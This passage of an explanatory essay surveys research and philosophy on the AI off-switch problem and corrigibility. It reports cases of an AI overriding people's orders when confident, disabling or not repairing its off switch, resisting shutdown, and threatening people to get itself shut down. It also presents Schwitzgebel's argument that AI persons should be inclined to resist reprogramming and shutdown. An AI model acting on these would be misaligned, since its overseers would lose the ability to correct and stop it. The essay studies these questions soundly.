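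Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Few people would call that car a rebel. But the grandmother's robot might decide that she is no better a judge than the toddler, and then ignore her for the same reason.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what the person wants will readily defer to her, but it won't know which action to propose. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of the model, has a similar result. When the person's judgement is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, so a system that ignores its own uncertainty is risky.

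### What obedience costs

The person in the off-switch game makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders and gradually infers from them what the person values. Each time, it does what it estimates is best for her, which may not be what she ordered. The paper measures the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as how much more value she can expect from it than from a robot that always obeys.

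If the robot's model of her is accurate, she gains from its independence whenever she is less than perfectly rational. But the robot can only do better than her orders by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues prove that for the best possible robot to always obey, the person must never give a bad order. In their simulations, the robot starts out obedient and disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

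This assumes that the robot knows what sorts of things a person can care about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those things out of the robot's model, it obeyed less than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. For instance, a care robot that did not know people value making their own decisions might attribute every refusal of help to confusion. Adding irrelevant things to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient.

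Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test its model. The robot obeys its first few orders while working out what it would have done on its own. With one simple method of inference, its choice should nearly always match a person's first order. If the two often differ, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

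Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also think that a machine that always does what people ask would be less useful and possibly unsafe. They add that machines will sometimes be wrong to refuse, and that the people in charge sometimes shouldn't accept the refusal. A robot that objects and then lets someone overrule it is still deferring, unlike one that crushes the pill into the yoghurt.

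### Why uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it wants to help and asking is a good way to find out how. It has no separate desire to defer, so it will stop asking whenever it sees a better way to help.

Even a small chance of human error may be enough to make an assistant stop deferring. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. Rob therefore does better to book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer is misleading, whether because she mumbles, lies or doesn't know what she wants. Neth notes that as long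 as there is some chance of error, however small, a sufficiently confident Rob will stop asking.

The off-switch game was meant to spare designers the job of specifying exactly what people want. Neth points out that they would instead have to give Rob the right initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. He borrows an example from Russell in which a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The machine may go ahead if it is confident that people would accept this and doubts that asking them would reveal their real wishes. Rob could also listen to Alice's answer and then ignore it, since he can want information from her without wanting to let her decide.

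Learning makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot in the numerical example watches the person for a year and becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, instead of 90 per cent. Acting at once is now worth 9.7, and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε. The robot therefore stops asking if the person's error rate is above 2 per cent, where before the limit was 18 per cent. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses the objection that a robot that has learned everything it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. The objection came from MIRI, the research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in answer to Russell's group at Berkeley. This might not matter if the robot had correctly learned what people want, but people want an off switch mainly in case it has learned the wrong thing and is sure of it.

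A programming mistake could have the same effect from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which errors in the robot's model of what people value remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on a weaker assumption, for example that one small, verified part of the program works.

Even a perfectly rational person and a perfectly helpful machine may do better if the machine sometimes acts without asking first. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code it has found suits the old version or the new one. Neither can tell the other what they know. The four combinations are equally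 likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each. Not running it has a value of 0.

| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to say yes only if she has the new system, which is worth 1 on average. But if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. She would want it to do this, even though it bypasses her in half the cases.

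Giving people more information is an obvious remedy, but it can backfire if they still know less than the assistant. Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without making the outcome worse. Short of that, telling the person more, or the assistant less, in some cases means that the assistant defers less often under the best arrangement.

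### Corrigibility

A designer could instead try to make the agent accept correction whether or not it thinks correction will help. In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky, introduced the term "corrigible" for an agent that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" (quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). The phrase "what its creators regard as" means the agent should cooperate even if it thinks the creators are wrong.

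Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the requirements that Soares and his colleagues set. A corrigible agent:

1. tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

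An agent can meet the first of these by not caring either way, but the third and fourth require it to do something.

The best-known proposal, utility indifference, has a problem here. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 if it finishes its task and 0 if someone presses the shutdown button first. The designers add a compensating 10 only if someone presses the button. The robot now expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to prevent the press or cause it.

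If the robot's off switch breaks and repairing it would reduce the robot's utility from 10 to 9, the robot won't repair it. It would also cut the cable to the switch if the cable were in its way. If it built a second robot to help with the task, it would have no reason to give that robot a working off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the most Soares and his colleagues could achieve was a robot that doesn't care whether it disables its off switch or switches itself off.

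The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that indifference to shutdown is equivalent, in a certain sense, to ignorance, because the agent acts as if nobody will ever shut it down. An indifferent cooking robot would take no care over what happens to a pan of hot oil if someone switches the robot off. Shutdown doesn't frustrate an indifferent agent, but the agent has no desire to defer either, so a small inconvenience can give it a reason to resist.

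*The Veto Variable* still describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent simply maximises its total reward, no single reward function can meet all the criteria of Soares and his colleagues in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments the agent can switch off, which earns nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it earns a large fixed amount at every later step. The proof covers only this simple design, and it leaves open whether such an agent could meet the criteria in some of these environments. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a more hopeful result, a method for converting any goal into a version that accepts updates. The paper claims that the converted agent shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't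 try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goal. The method has to be extended to ensure that any new agents the converted agent builds are also corrigible.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed building an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. Its designers would normally require it to do useful work before it could shut down. If it became capable enough to escape their control, it would presumably use its new abilities to switch itself off. People would then learn that it had become dangerous, and would have lost only the use of that one machine.

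An order to shut down can't frustrate an agent that wants to be shut down, but an order to keep working does. The agent might do something alarming, or threaten to, so that people panic and switch it off. It might also try to make sure nobody ever turns it on again. Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons covers such agents too. Thorstad doesn't think seeking shutdown is always bad, since people would be glad if an agent about to cause a catastrophe asked to be switched off. Still, an agent that works only because its owners keep it from what it wants is in much the same position as a human captive, even though its owners gave it the desire to shut down.

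### Training agents to defer

Researchers have recently tried to train agents to have no preference about how long they run, which is the idea behind Thornley's POST-agency. Thorstad describes 2026 experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which simple agents collected coins in a grid world and could press a button to postpone shutdown. The training rewarded agents for choosing at random between shorter and longer runs, and for collecting as many coins as they could in whichever run they chose. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

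Thorstad objects that this wastes a lot of coins. Suppose the run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and a second coin takes more than two steps to reach. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. The trained agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same even if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that anyone has shown it is justified.

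His own suggestion begins with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat it if nobody has said anything, but has a different preference if he gives the order. In the same way, an agent could prefer staying on to being off and still prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

Thorstad sees two ways this could work. The agent might treat the request as a sign that carrying on would be disastrous, as the robot in the off-switch game does. Or it might care about respecting people's requests for their own sake. Only the second reason still applies if the agent is convinced that the person is mistaken, so it is closer to a real desire to defer. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe must show that agents will have neither reason. He adds that his dog doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. That is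 a fair reply to people who think resistance is nearly inevitable, but it doesn't show how to give a machine the dog's willingness to let go.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that training could instil a desire to defer if it rewarded deference and penalised attempts to avoid shutdown. The hope is that an agent which mostly wants correction will help people correct its remaining flaws, making its corrigibility stable. *The Veto Variable* calls the search for agents that welcome correction the strongest available reply to its argument that every agent has an incentive to resist being overridden.

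The evidence is mixed. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. That training rewarded answers people liked, not deference specifically, and the models were only answering questionnaires. Davaripour tried to shift a small model's answers from keeping a process running to accepting shutdown by altering its internal activity as it answered. This worked in only two of 96 new shutdown scenarios, and in each of those only when the answers appeared in one of the two possible orders.

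In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks for a limited kind of deference. Claude should give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. It may disagree, and may refuse to take part in something it thinks is seriously wrong, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic's main reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

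A weakness of the off-switch game is that a confident robot stops deferring to the human. Under the constitution, which responds to this weakness, confidence is not a good enough reason to stop deferring, because a model with bad values would be just as confident. An agent that fully accepted this could still be frustrated. It might want to finish a task, say so, and accept shutdown anyway. The constitution describes what a developer wants from a model, but it doesn't show that training produces such a model.

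### Whether a deferential agent can have values of its own

The grandmother's robot cares about her health and thinks she needs the pill, but puts it away because she tells it to. If it would defer like this about anything, someone might doubt that it has values of its own.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, takes up the case of Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an Artificial Friend, as intelligent and emotional as a human being, whose makers designed her to be devoted to a girl called Josie. No selfish choice could make her happier than doing her best for Josie. Schwitzgebel calls an AI "safe" if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match human goals. He then argues:

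1. Safe and aligned AI systems cannot reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

Klara may in some sense be able to rebel but never want to. To cover her case, Schwitzgebel offers a version about inclination instead of ability, in which such an AI should tend to question its designers' values and resist oppression. He bases this on self-respect, which he thinks Klara lacks because she doesn't see herself as Josie's equal.

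His conclusion is about what people should build. If anything, he agrees with the argument for docile machines about what such machines will do. He writes that Klara "will not be leading the robot revolution", and he objects to building her partly for that reason. He does not object to a safe and aligned AI that lacks moral standing, and he would make an exception to his objection if nothing else could save humanity.

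Petersen compares willing robots to people who like humble jobs, so Schwitzgebel describes Cam, who has cleaned the student cafeteria at his university since the 1980s. Cam enjoys the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot that chose the same life could have plenty of self-respect. But it would be neither safe nor aligned in Schwitzgebel's sense, because it would quit if conditions became bad and wouldn't give up its motorcycle just because somebody else wanted it.

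Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, imagines an artificial servant whose strongest desire is to serve people. Serving brings it enormous satisfaction, but it can overcome this desire with great effort. Chomanski argues that the law should generally permit people to build such servants even if doing so is wrong, with a possible exception for extremely servile ones.

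Chomanski compares the designer to a professor who meets a new student with no idea what she wants to do. Over time the professor instils in her a real love of philosophy and a tolerance for long, difficult texts, because he wants an heir for his own theories. Chomanski thinks this is wrong, but he points out that the student had no competing ambitions for the professor to override.

A deferential agent's values can be its own even though someone else put them there, just as a retriever's love of fetching is its own. A better reason to doubt that they are its own is that they never determine what it does once someone gives an order. If Chomanski's servant can overcome its desire to serve, something else must be able to matter more to it, perhaps protecting a child in the house from cruelty, and that would give it something to rebel over. If nothing could ever matter more, it would have nothing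 to rebel over, but its other values would affect what it does only when nobody had given it an order.

Accepting correction requires less than full obedience. A civil servant can argue against a policy, refuse to carry it out and still hand over the files to whoever replaces her. She acts on her own values but doesn't stop the government from going ahead. An agent that deferred in this way could still have values that affect nearly everything it does, including what it refuses to do. Schwitzgebel would still find this too submissive in an AI with humanlike moral standing, since he thinks such an AI should be inclined to resist reprogramming and shutdown if people treated it badly enough.

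The civil servant keeps her convictions when she leaves, but an agent that accepts every correction must also accept one that removes the values behind its refusals. The bank's assistant could care about honesty and refuse to mislead a customer, yet still let the new managers retrain it, after which it would mislead customers willingly.
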